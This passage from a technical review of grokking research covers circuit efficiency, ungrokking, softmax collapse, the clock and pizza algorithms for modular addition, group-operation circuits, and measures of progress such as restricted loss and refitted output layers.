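Varma and colleagues checked that these ingredients are enough using a simulation with two fixed lookup tables. The general table is right on all questions, while the memorising table is right on training questions and confidently wrong on test questions. Training adjusts only the tables' strengths, *w*_G and *w*_M. Multiplying every weight in a ReLU network with κ layers by *c* multiplies its output by *c*^κ, so they assume a table of strength *w* needs weights of total size *Pw*^(1/κ), where *P* is the total size at strength 1.

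On training questions both tables support the right answer, so the training loss depends only on *w*_G + *w*_M. For a given sum, weight decay favours the split that minimises

*P*_G² *w*_G^(2/κ) + *P*_M² *w*_M^(2/κ).

In the simulation, κ was 1.2 and *P*_M was twice *P*_G. With these values, the best split makes the general table eight times as strong as the memorising one. If κ is 2 or more, the best split uses only the more efficient table.

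The simulated network grokked. Test loss never fell when the general table was less efficient, and it fell along with training loss when both tables grew equally fast. The simulation shows that these ingredients can produce grokking, but it doesn't show that real networks contain them.

Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 and measured their efficiency, meaning how large the weights must be to produce a given logit. They trained some networks on random answers, so that these could only memorise. To get networks that used only the general rule, they trained others on large parts of the addition table and kept those in which the waves produced by the rule accounted for over 95% of the logits' size. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same logit, but the networks that used the general rule did not.

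This is much better evidence for the second step than a falling sum of squared weights, but it has two weaknesses. Efficiency varied widely between random starts, and some networks that memorised were more efficient than those that generalised. Memorising random answers may also take larger weights than memorising real sums, because a network that memorises 5 + 8 can reuse the answer for 8 + 5.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

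If memorisation becomes less efficient as the training set grows and the general rule does not, the two should be equally efficient at some critical dataset size. Below that size, weight decay should favour memorisation, so a network that has already generalised should stop generalising if it continues training on a small enough part of the table. Varma and colleagues predicted this reversal and named it ungrokking.

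They trained networks on the whole table until test accuracy reached 100%, then continued on a subset. With small subsets, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell almost to zero, although training accuracy stayed at 100%. Accuracy dropped from high to low over a narrow range of subset sizes, which was almost the same for every weight decay they tried. Networks trained on many other arithmetic and permutation tasks also ungrokked.

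Ungrokking is strong evidence for the second and third steps, because the experimenters changed only the training data. The networks lost a circuit that still answered every training question correctly. Neural networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but this training data contained none. The loss is also inconsistent with the theory that a network finds the general rule by luck and then keeps it.

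The theory also predicts that the strength of weight decay shouldn't matter, since stronger decay penalises both circuits alike. But any other pressure towards small weights would give the same result, so this part of the experiment doesn't show that weight decay is responsible.

In theory, training near the critical size can end with either one circuit dominating or a lasting mixture of the two. A mixture would produce a late rise to middling test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They looked for it in 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, or 12% to 16% of the table. At least six runs ended this way, including one at 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at a middling level for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

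One run with 1,532 pairs stayed near 55% accuracy for about 10 million epochs, then reached 100% about 18 million epochs after the run began. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking when they trained networks on 20% of the table for 40,000 epochs, but this run suggests that those networks may have needed more training.

The critical dataset size also depends on where training starts. A network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 pairs to reach 70% test accuracy, while networks that had already generalised kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs. Varma and colleagues therefore call this concept oversimplified.

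### How frequencies compete

Efficiency explains why a network would favour the general circuit once it has begun to form, but not how it starts to form. He et al. proved part of the answer for networks without attention.

A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. For a given frequency, let α be the size of its wave in the neuron's input weights and φ its phase, and let β and ψ be the size and phase in the output weights. If the neuron squares its input and all weights are small, the frequency's contribution to the right answers is proportional to

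α²β cos(2φ − ψ).

The optimiser increases this quantity by moving the phases towards ψ = 2φ, the alignment that He and colleagues found in trained networks, and by making both waves grow once the phases are roughly aligned. At this stage the frequencies within a neuron do not affect one another.

Each wave's growth rate depends on a product of two sizes, so a small lead widens. If two perfectly aligned frequencies have the same ratio of α to β and start at sizes 1 and 0.8, the second reaches only 2.9 by the time the first reaches 10. He et al. proved that the frequency with the largest starting size and the best starting alignment comes to dominate the neuron. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

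The proof covers only early training from small weights, with neurons that square their input, and most of the accompanying experiments trained on the whole addition table. Within those limits, it shows that the training loss alone is enough to select and amplify a frequency, which changes the role of weight decay in the third step. In the grokking run that He and colleagues studied, weight decay pruned the losing frequencies.

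### Small weights are not enough

Gu and colleagues object that shrinking the weights only spaces the embeddings of neighbouring numbers evenly, and that whether the network then generalises depends on which pairs it trained on. To test this, they removed a square block or a strip of rows from the addition table modulo 97 and trained on 30% of the remaining pairs.

| Part removed | Approximate number of training pairs | Best test accuracy |
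|---|---|---|
| Square, 30 by 30 | 2,500 | 99% |
| Square, 60 by 60 | 1,700 | 57% |
| Strip of 40 rows | 1,700 | 90% |
| Strip of 67 rows | 850 | 8% |

Removing part of the table also reduces the number of training pairs. The 67-row strip leaves only about 9% of the table for training, and efficiency theory predicts failure when the training set is small enough. But the 60-by-60 square and the 40-row strip leave almost the same number of pairs, and their accuracies differ by more than 30 percentage points. A theory based only on dataset size doesn't explain that difference, so the arrangement of the data matters too.

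Nanda and colleagues' third step requires a general solution that fits the training data with smaller weights than memorisation does. They never claimed that small weights guarantee generalisation. Gu and colleagues' experiments limit when the third step applies, but they don't show that it fails in the main run.

### Grokking without weight decay

A more serious objection is that some networks grok without weight decay. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that networks trained without weight decay often fail to grok because of rounding errors.

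Once a network answers every training question correctly, it can lower its loss by scaling up all its logits. If the right answer's logit is 5 above each of the 112 others, doubling all the logits cuts the loss from 0.56 to 0.005 without changing any answer. Prieto and colleagues found that this scaling dominates the updates after memorisation. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number much smaller than 10⁻⁷ to 1 gives exactly 1. When the right logit is far enough ahead, the computed loss and the gradient on that logit are therefore exactly zero, which Prieto and colleagues call softmax collapse.

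A network with two hidden layers was trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 113, without weight decay. With the usual softmax, its test accuracy stayed at chance. When the exponential in the softmax was replaced with a function that grows much more slowly, the network grokked while its weights grew substantially. In another experiment, networks generalised without a long delay when the part of each update that only scales the logits was removed.

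These interventions on training refute the idea that grokking requires weight decay or shrinking weights. They also suggest that weight decay helps in another way, by keeping the logits small so that learning can continue.

The result casts doubt on the one intervention in the original argument. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained without weight decay may have failed to generalise because nothing favoured the general rule, or because rounding stopped its training. They computed the loss in 64-bit arithmetic, which delays the rounding problem, but Prieto and colleagues found that this was not enough for their network.

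Replacing the softmax changes the loss function, and the new loss might itself favour general solutions. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the same loss and correcting only its rounding. A network trained without weight decay to compute *a*² + *b*² modulo 97 reached 61% test accuracy with the standard code, then fell to 23% after the loss spiked. With the corrected code, it went on to reach 85%.

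The correction also eliminated slingshots, the loss spikes that Nanda and colleagues suspected acted as hidden regularisation. This fits an experiment in the 2023 paper, where lowering the precision of the loss produced slingshots in a one-layer network. The 85% result therefore required neither weight decay nor slingshots. Weight decay still helped in other runs. On addition modulo 31, networks with weight decay and the corrected loss all reached 100%, compared with an average of 94% for the standard loss.

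Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete because it relies on weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent already tends toward efficient circuits and that weight decay strengthens this tendency. Growing weights don't contradict this, because a network can become more efficient as it grows if its logits increase more than the larger weights would ordinarily cause. This would explain why grokking is possible but slow without weight decay, though it remains a conjecture.

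### From fixed to learned features

Other theories attribute the delay to a change in how the network learns, rather than to the sizes of two solutions. Prieto and colleagues credit this view to Kumar and colleagues and to Lyu and colleagues. In the first stage, called lazy training, the network's internal features stay close to their random starting values, and the network fits the training data by adjusting only how it combines them. In the second, called rich training, the features themselves change, and then the network generalises. These theories cover some shallow networks without regularisation, but Prieto and colleagues point out that they do not explain why deeper networks, or networks with cross-entropy loss, often need weight decay to reach the second stage.

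Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, proved that a similar separation can occur in a very simple model. Each input contains one informative number, ε*y*, where *y* is the right answer (+1 or −1) and ε is small, along with many random numbers **z**. The model's output is

*uv*ε*y* + **w** · **z**,

and training adjusts *u*, *v* and **w**. The weights on the random numbers adapt quickly and can fit most training answers by coincidence. The informative part grows slowly, over a time proportional to 1/ε, because ε scales down its gradient. The model can therefore grok with no weight decay.

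In this model, weight decay can prevent generalisation. When the signal is weak, *u* and *v* must be large, so weight decay heavily penalises the general part, which is the opposite of the second step in the original argument. With 400 examples, 360 random numbers per input and ε = 0.01, test accuracy stayed below the 95% target under a weight decay of 0.001, but reached it with weaker decay or none.

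The proof does not directly apply to modular addition because it assumes fewer random numbers than training examples. Under that assumption, memorisation can't fit the answers exactly, and the remaining error makes the informative part grow. When there are more random numbers than examples, the model can memorise perfectly and stays at chance on new data. The modular addition network can also memorise its whole training set, but its cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero, so training can still reduce it.

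These theories are compatible with circuit efficiency, because they concern why the general rule is slower to learn. Song and Ye found correlational evidence that this difference in speed matters for grokking. They trained transformers of many sizes on modular division, and separately measured how long each size took to memorise an equivalent set of random answers. Larger networks memorised faster. The size at which memorising became faster than generalising was correlated with the size at which grokking began, but did not match it exactly.

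### Removing the memorised answers

The fourth step has the weakest support. Varma and colleagues followed one randomly chosen run and estimated how much each circuit contributed to the right answer's logit. The general circuit was contributing more than memorisation by step 1,500, but test loss began to fall only around step 3,500. After step 4,000, test loss kept falling even though the general circuit's contribution was shrinking. The later improvement probably came from the removal of wrong answers, as the fourth step requires. But this is a correlation within one run, and the estimates tend to include some memorised answers in the general circuit's contribution. The jump also doesn't require an overall fall in the weights, which were still growing when test loss dropped in the run that He and colleagues studied.

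Stopping the circuit from growing during training would be a more direct test. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) reports a related experiment on two-layer transformers, in which most of the change in the attention weights lay along a few directions. Suppressing movement outside those directions prevented grokking on four arithmetic operations, and stronger suppression had a stronger effect. Increasing the curvature of the loss in the other directions had no effect. But the few main directions are a tiny part of a space with about 290,000 dimensions, so the suppression may have blocked much more than the general circuit.

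Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani bypassed grokking with a sparsity penalty that acts more directly on the Fourier structure. Their result is good evidence that forming this structure earlier makes the model generalise earlier. But the penalty probably also discourages memorisation, which uses many frequencies and competes with the circuit, so the experiment can't separate the effect of growing the circuit from the effect of reducing memorisation.

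## Other algorithms and other tasks

Restricted and excluded loss both rely on a description of one network's algorithm, but another network may solve the same task differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported such a difference among small transformers trained to add modulo 59. They call the Fourier multiplication algorithm the "clock" because it adds the angles for the two numbers. Some of their networks instead seemed to use the "pizza" algorithm, the variant whose neurons Yip and colleagues later explained.

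### Averaging two points on a circle

Both algorithms place the numbers on circles, but the pizza algorithm averages the points for *a* and *b* instead of adding their angles. This average lies inside the circle, and its direction depends on *a* + *b*.

On a twelve-hour clock, 1 is at 30° and 3 is at 90°, so the midpoint for 1 + 3 = 4 is at 60°. The sum 8 + 8 also gives 4, and its midpoint is directly opposite, at 240°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 4 lie on the line through these two points and the centre. Doubling 60° gives 120°, the angle for 4, and doubling 240° gives the same angle after a full turn. Each answer has its own line, and the regions nearest to the lines look like slices of pizza.

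Absolute values are enough to roughly double an angle, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is always within 0.17 of cos 2*t*. ReLU neurons can produce absolute values, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). The clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do.

The pizza algorithm fails when two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 10. In general, the midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, and this factor carries over to the logits:

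clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite each other on a circle, but some pairs nearly are. Using several frequencies helps because a pair that is nearly opposite at one frequency is usually closer together at another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network's embedding, accuracy fell from 100% to 32.8%.

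### Which algorithm forms

Zhong and colleagues devised two tests to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of *a* and *b*. In a pizza network the two responses should match, because only the sum of the embeddings matters. Distance irrelevance is calculated from the logits of the correct answers. It is their average spread among pairs with the same *a* − *b*, divided by their spread over all pairs. A value near 0 means that *a* − *b* largely determines the logit, as the pizza formula predicts.

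| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, equal attention | 99.4% | 0.17 |
| Learned attention | 33.4% | 0.85 |

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention partway between fixed and learned. Networks with mostly fixed attention used the pizza algorithm and those with mostly learned attention used the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to use the clock algorithm. They suggest that extra width makes the other layers more capable but helps attention less.

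Networks with ordinary learned attention don't always use the clock algorithm. "The Clock and the Pizza" reports one such network, of width 1,024, that passed both tests for the pizza algorithm, though it took several tries to obtain. The paper also describes a pizza-like pattern that appeared early in the training of a network with learned attention and gradually disappeared.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% validation accuracy had circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. To count as circular, an embedding's four main directions of variation had to match single waves almost perfectly, so some of the other networks may still have used waves. But some embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

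### Whether the clock is a separate algorithm

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock does not arise in practice. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the neurons by frequency, and examined the values entering the ReLU. In both networks these values formed a filled disc, the pattern produced by adding the two embeddings. If attention had already added the angles, the values would have traced a circle, with one point for each sum. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance.

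This is strong evidence that the published clock also does most of its multiplication in its neurons. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied seems to combine the two methods, since its attention heads produce some of the products and its neurons produce the rest.

A third arrangement appears when a network without attention receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Each neuron can then shift the waves for *a* and *b* by different amounts, and the values entering the ReLU form a torus in four dimensions. If the two shifts vary independently, different neurons are weak on different pairs, so the dependence on *a* − *b* should average out. This would explain why Zhong and colleagues measured very high distance irrelevance in such networks, even though they have no attention to do the multiplying. Distance irrelevance is calculated from the logits, and more than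 one mechanism can produce the same logits.

### The measures applied to a pizza network

The logit ablations keep or remove waves that depend on *a* and *b* only through their sum. In an ideal pizza network, keeping these waves replaces the factor |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| with its average over all pairs with the same sum, which is about 0.64. The table shows the effect at a single frequency.

| Angle between *a* and *b* | Strength in the network | Kept for restricted loss | Left for excluded loss |
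|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| 180° | 0 | 0.64 | −0.64 |

Restricted loss would overstate the network's performance here, because the ablation gives opposite pairs a signal that the network does not produce. Excluded loss would no longer measure performance without the algorithm, because part of the algorithm would remain, favouring the right answer when the two numbers are close together and disfavouring it when they are far apart.

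These errors are probably small in many fully trained pizza networks, because the weak second frequency that Yip and colleagues found largely compensates for the missing signal. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle, which removes this compensation, the clock formula explained only 75% of the variance in the logits, while the pizza formula explained 99%. Restricted loss may therefore be less accurate at checkpoints where the second frequency does not yet fully compensate.

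### One procedure behind both

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe both algorithms as versions of one procedure, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that leave a given remainder form a set called a coset, and the answer is the only number in both cosets.

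This method needs a modulus with suitable factors, such as 91 = 7 × 13, and a prime modulus such as 59 or 113 has none. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a run of numbers that are neighbours on the circle for a given frequency. With modulus 113 and frequency 14, the numbers 21, 29, 37, 45 and 53 are neighbours, because a step of 8 covers almost exactly one full turn. A neuron with this frequency can narrow the answer down to such a run. A neuron with another frequency, such as 35, can then separate 37 from 45.

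They prove that a few random frequencies are usually enough. If a network uses *m* random frequencies with equal strength, the right answer leads every other by more than δ*m* with probability at least ρ, provided that

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where *n* is the modulus. For *n* = 113, four frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead above 0.4. The required number grows only with the logarithm of *n*, and the number of frequencies in their trained networks grew in the same way.

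They also fitted waves to the neurons of networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, and replaced the neurons with the fits. Accuracy did not fall in most settings. With modulus 66, the networks favoured frequencies that divide the modulus, which correspond to exact cosets.

These results show that very different networks add with a small number of waves. The link to the Chinese Remainder Theorem is looser. McCracken and colleagues expected networks to use the theorem exactly when the modulus allowed it, but they often found only one frequency that divided the modulus, alongside others that didn't. Also, with a prime modulus, a single frequency distinguishes all the answers, though by small margins, whereas in the theorem, several numbers share each remainder.

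The account also doesn't specify which parts of the computation attention and the neurons each perform, or how many neurons each frequency needs. The proof assumes the waves and does not explain why training produces them. McCracken and colleagues can't explain why networks with only one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn all the frequencies instead of a few. Their account gives someone computing restricted loss a good reason to look for waves in a new network, but it doesn't determine which combinations of waves to keep.

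### From clock arithmetic to permutations

The rotations of a clock form a group, a set of operations in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the set, and every operation can be undone. So do the permutations, or rearrangements, of a row of objects. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine two operations from several kinds of groups. Their main example was S₅, the 120 permutations of five objects.

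Their proposed algorithm uses representations, which assign a matrix ρ(*a*) to each operation *a* so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations. The network looks up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), multiplies them, and gives each possible answer *c* the logit

tr(ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*)ρ(*c*⁻¹)),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and *c*⁻¹ is the operation that undoes *c*. The trace is largest when *c* is the right answer. For clock arithmetic, the matrices are rotations of a plane and the trace is 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The Fourier multiplication algorithm is therefore a special case, and each frequency is one representation.

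The permutations of three objects are few enough to work through by hand. If *b* swaps the second and third positions and *a* swaps the first and second, then applying *b* to ABC gives ACB, and applying *a* to that gives CAB, the correct answer. The network can score the six possible answers with two representations. In the standard representation, an answer's score is the number of positions where it agrees with CAB, minus 1. In the sign representation, the score is 1 if an even number of swaps turns CAB into the answer and −1 if an odd number does.

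| Answer | Positions that agree | Standard | Sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAB | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| ABC or BCA | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| ACB, BAC or CBA | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The sign alone would leave three answers tied. Chughtai and colleagues found the same two representations in their main S₅ network, and these representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Other networks trained on S₅ from different random starts learned different combinations of representations.

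### Restricted and excluded loss for groups

Chughtai and colleagues define the two losses much as before, but ablate the neurons instead of the logits. To compute restricted loss, they keep only the parts of the neurons' activations that correspond to ρ(*ab*), the matrix of the combined operation, in the representations the network learned to use. To compute excluded loss, they remove those parts.

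The main S₅ network went through the same three phases. Memorisation lasted until about epoch 2,000, circuit formation until epoch 87,000 and cleanup until epoch 120,000. The network learned the sign representation around epoch 250, during memorisation, and the standard representation only around epoch 50,000. In another run, test loss fell, levelled off while the network learned an additional representation, and then fell again.

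They also computed both losses for finished networks on seven groups, averaging over four runs in each case. Their conclusion that restriction does not harm performance holds for S₅, but not for modular addition:

| Task and network | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₅, no attention | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 11.7 |
| S₅, transformer | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 17.8 |
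| Addition modulo 113, no attention | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0069 | 5.95 |
| Addition modulo 113, transformer | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.021 | 9.42 |
| Addition modulo 118, transformer | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.255 | 15.9 |

In the last three rows, restricted loss is between about 400 and 1.5 million times the test loss, so the ablation must have removed something useful. Nanda and colleagues made a similar change to the neurons of their own network and the loss fell, so the task isn't the problem. A single bad run could also dominate an average of four runs. But excluded loss is higher than random guessing would give in every row, so all these networks depend on the parts the algorithm identifies.

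### Cosets or matrices

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network on permutations of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. They found that the values entering a neuron were nearly constant on cosets. One type of coset contains all the permutations that move a particular object to a particular position.

In the three-object example, a neuron can use cosets to check whether A finishes second. Let its input from *b* be 2, 0 or −2 if *b* moves A to the first, second or third position. Let its input from *a* be −2, 0 or 2 if the object that *a* moves into second place comes from the first, second or third position. The inputs sum to zero exactly when the two positions match, and then A finishes second. In the example, *b* leaves A in first place, which gives 2, and *a* moves the first object to second place,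 which gives −2.

The neuron therefore outputs zero if A finishes second. If it fires, the network lowers the logits of CAB and BAC, the two answers with A in second place. A ReLU also outputs zero when its input is negative, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to cover those cases. Enough checks of this kind rule out every wrong answer.

Stander and colleagues presented this as an alternative to the matrix algorithm. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that the two descriptions are compatible. An equilateral triangle centred on zero with a flat base four units long has corners at horizontal positions −2, 0 and 2, the same values as in the example. Each permutation of three objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges the triangle's corners. The neuron's input, which is constant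 on cosets, is therefore also the horizontal position of a corner after the matrix has moved it.

Wu and colleagues call such a set of corners a ρ-set. In their account, a circuit has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of corners, including a corner paired with itself. For S₅, the standard representation needs five corners and 25 neurons. Another representation with matrices of the same size needs ten corners and 100 neurons, which may explain why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned it less often.

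Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into programs that compute a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy without running it on every input. On 100 networks trained on S₅, the programs based on the coset explanation never guaranteed more than 0%. Those based on the ρ-set explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks but 0% for roughly half. In many of these failures, the weights visibly differed from the ρ-set pattern. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against it, because the program may make needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

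They also repeated Stander and colleagues' experiments on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, these networks have no useful exact cosets, yet every intervention changed performance in the same direction as before. For example, replacing the ReLU with an absolute value lowered the loss in both cases. The results were consistent with the coset explanation but could not distinguish it from others.

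This also weakens McCracken and colleagues' wider claim. They extend their account to permutations using the coset explanation, which they treat as a refutation of the matrix algorithm. Their approximate cosets do exist modulo 53, but a definition broad enough to cover that case is less informative about how any particular network works.

### How a partial description affects the measures

The dispute about cosets makes little difference to restricted and excluded loss, because both depend on which parts of the activations a researcher keeps or removes, not on how the neurons produced them. In all the networks that Wu and colleagues examined, including those whose full algorithm remained unexplained, individual neurons fitted both the matrix and the coset descriptions. A researcher can therefore find the right parts to ablate even if they misunderstand the computation.

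Overlooking part of the algorithm is more serious. Suppose a researcher had found only the sign representation in the main S₅ network. Removing it from the logits raised the loss to just 0.0006, because the standard representation is enough to determine the answer. Keeping only the sign would leave 60 answers tied, with a loss of at least ln 60, or 4.09. Both results would suggest that the network had hardly learned a general rule, although it had learned one almost perfectly.

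A low excluded loss is therefore poor evidence that a network has only memorised. A high one is more informative because it shows that the network depends on whatever the ablation removed, even if the researcher's description of the algorithm is wrong. Restricted loss is a useful check on that description at the end of training. If it is far above the test loss, as in the modular addition networks of Chughtai and colleagues, the description is missing something important. If it is low, the remaining parts are enough to give the right answers, unless the ablation itself has supplied a missing signal, as it would in a pizza network.

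Passing this check at the end of training does not validate the earlier part of the curve. The network that ended as a clock but looked like a pizza early in training may have used a different method at that stage. Chughtai and colleagues also saw some small networks replace the sign representation with another late in training. Measures based on the final network would then understate the network's earlier progress, as they do when a network drops a frequency in modular addition.

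## Measures that need no known algorithm, and attempts at prediction

Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that restricted and excluded loss require a known algorithm and cannot predict when test accuracy will jump. Later researchers have tried to fix both problems, mostly in small arithmetic networks.

### Distances between neighbouring numbers

The simplest general measure is the one that Gu and colleagues proposed, the average distance between the embeddings of neighbouring numbers. They call it the main embedding difference. If φ(*i*) is the embedding of the number *i*, the measure is

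(1/*p*) Σ |φ(*i* + 1) − φ(*i*)|, with *i* running from 0 to *p* − 1 and φ(*p*) = φ(0).

Gu and colleagues derive it from an argument about weight decay. A network that adds correctly must treat all pairs with the same sum alike, and they argue that small weights then force neighbouring numbers close together.

But consecutive numbers need not be neighbours on the network's circles. With 113 numbers on each circle, the points for 5 and 6 are 45° apart at frequency 14 and 166° apart at frequency 52. If the five key frequencies of the 2023 network formed equally large circles, consecutive numbers would be about 18% further apart than in a random embedding of the same overall size. Organising an embedding into waves therefore doesn't have to bring consecutive numbers closer together. A likelier reason for the measure's fall is that weight decay shrinks the whole embedding, in which case the measure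 indirectly tracks the size of the weights.

It also requires ordered inputs with embeddings. Gu and colleagues made ResNet-18, a much larger image-processing network, grok by training it to add the class numbers of four small pictures. That network has no embedding table from which to compute the distance.

### A new output layer on frozen features

Another approach is to test whether the network's features, meaning the activations of its last hidden layer, could support better answers than the network currently gives. At a checkpoint, a researcher freezes the features and fits a new output layer to them, using only the training pairs. If the new layer does well on held-out pairs and the network's own output layer does not, the features are already good enough to generalise and the original output layer is the obstacle.

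Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, fit the new layer by ridge regression. They choose the matrix *B* that minimises

Σ |*h*(*x*)*B* − *t*(*x*)|² + τ|*B*|²,

where the sum runs over the training pairs, *h*(*x*) is the list of features for the pair *x*, and *t*(*x*) has a 1 for the right answer and a 0 for every other answer, less the average. The second term keeps the new weights small. This problem has an exact solution, so the fit requires no further training. The run itself continues with its old output layer.

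In their main experiment, they used 80% of the addition table modulo 31 to train a network with one layer of 512 ReLU neurons and no attention. They fixed the settings and a window of training, from update 4,500 to 12,000, before starting 20 new runs. In that window, training accuracy was 100% in every run and the training loss varied by less than 8%, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 92% and 98%. The refitted layer's accuracy was first recorded at 90% at update 6,500 in all 20 runs. The networks themselves reached 90% between updates 9,631 and 11,665, at least 3,100 updates later.

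The loss in these runs was flat at about 1.5, whereas it was close to zero in the 2023 run. The network classified every training pair correctly, but a loss of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of only 22% on the right answer. The optimiser was also unusual because, apart from weight decay, it moves the weights a fixed distance at each step, however small the gradient is. A flat loss therefore doesn't mean that the weights have stopped moving. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used a more conventional gradient step in deeper networks, the networks still generalised, but their training loss kept falling in the process.

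The refit's lead also depends on the network. In 30 runs of transformers trained on arithmetic modulo 89 or 113, the refit reached 50% accuracy after the network did, with median delays between 500 and 1,200 updates. Ridge regression evidently made worse use of those features than the network's own output layer. For the transformers, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan switched to a refit with a Fourier filter, which again requires some knowledge of the solution.

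Even when the refit improves before the network does, it needs careful interpretation. They prove that for certain constructed starting weights, the refit is almost perfect from the first update, while the network fails on nearly all held-out pairs until a chosen later step. But the features in this construction can express every possible table of answers from the start. The refit improves because small changes in the features lead ridge regression to a better rule among the many that fit the training pairs. The construction is far from practical, since it needs *p*²(*p* − 1)² neurons, or 864,900 for a modulus of 31, but it illustrates that a refit's accuracy depends on both the features and the fitting method.

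A companion measure, the Fourier fraction, requires no fitting. For each neuron, it averages the activation over all pairs with the same sum, then calculates the share of the neuron's variance that these averages explain. Despite its name, it needs only the right answers and no Fourier transform. It rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 in the 20 runs. For comparison, even an ideal network of neurons that square their input reaches only 0.4, because its neurons also contain waves in *a* − *b*, 2*a* and 2*b*.

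### Slow features and a fast output layer

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) use the same division to explain the delay in grokking. They argue that a network's features improve slowly throughout training, while its output layer quickly adapts to the training examples. They tested this on modular addition, permutations of five objects and sparse parity.

Their main measure of the features is the critical dimension. They group the features of all inputs by correct answer, then project them onto random subspaces with fewer and fewer dimensions. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions in which flat boundaries can still separate the groups at least half the time. Compact groups that are far apart stay separable in fewer dimensions, so a lower value is better.

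On test inputs, between 5% and 50% of the total fall in critical dimension came before test accuracy began to rise, depending on the task and the type of network. On training inputs, the range was 20% to 80%. A strict reading of the lazy-to-rich theory implies that features stay fixed until test accuracy jumps, so critical dimension should barely fall before then. The upper ends of these ranges are clear evidence against that reading, but the lower end for test inputs is not. Each figure is also an average of only three runs.

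For the output layer, Chou and colleagues measure how closely the similarity between two inputs' features matches whether the inputs share an answer. The closer the match, the faster the output layer can learn the right answers from those features. Before the jump, the match was much closer on training inputs than on test inputs, so updates to the output layer mainly improved answers on the training examples. This gap closed as the networks generalised and was much smaller in control runs without grokking.

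The same measures can distinguish between late improvements with different causes. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had reported grokking in a network trained on only 1,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with unusually large starting weights. Chou and colleagues found that before the late rise in test accuracy, the critical dimension grew and a refitted output layer became less accurate, so the features were getting worse. With ordinary starting weights and more training data, both the delay and the deterioration disappeared. They conclude that the unusual training set-up caused this network's delay, and that its late improvement did not come from features that had been gradually getting better. Restricted loss could not have helped here because nobody has worked out an algorithm for recognising digits.

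### Loops in the embedding

In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) use a method that doesn't involve waves to look for the circle that modular addition networks form. They treat the embeddings of the numbers as points and link any two that are within a distance ε of each other. As ε increases, the links can form a loop, which later fills in. The loop's persistence is the value of ε at which it fills in minus the value at which it appears. For example, twelve points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 form a loop at ε = 0.52 that fills in at ε = 1.73, so its persistence is 1.21. Randomly scattered points also form loops, but most fill in soon after they appear.

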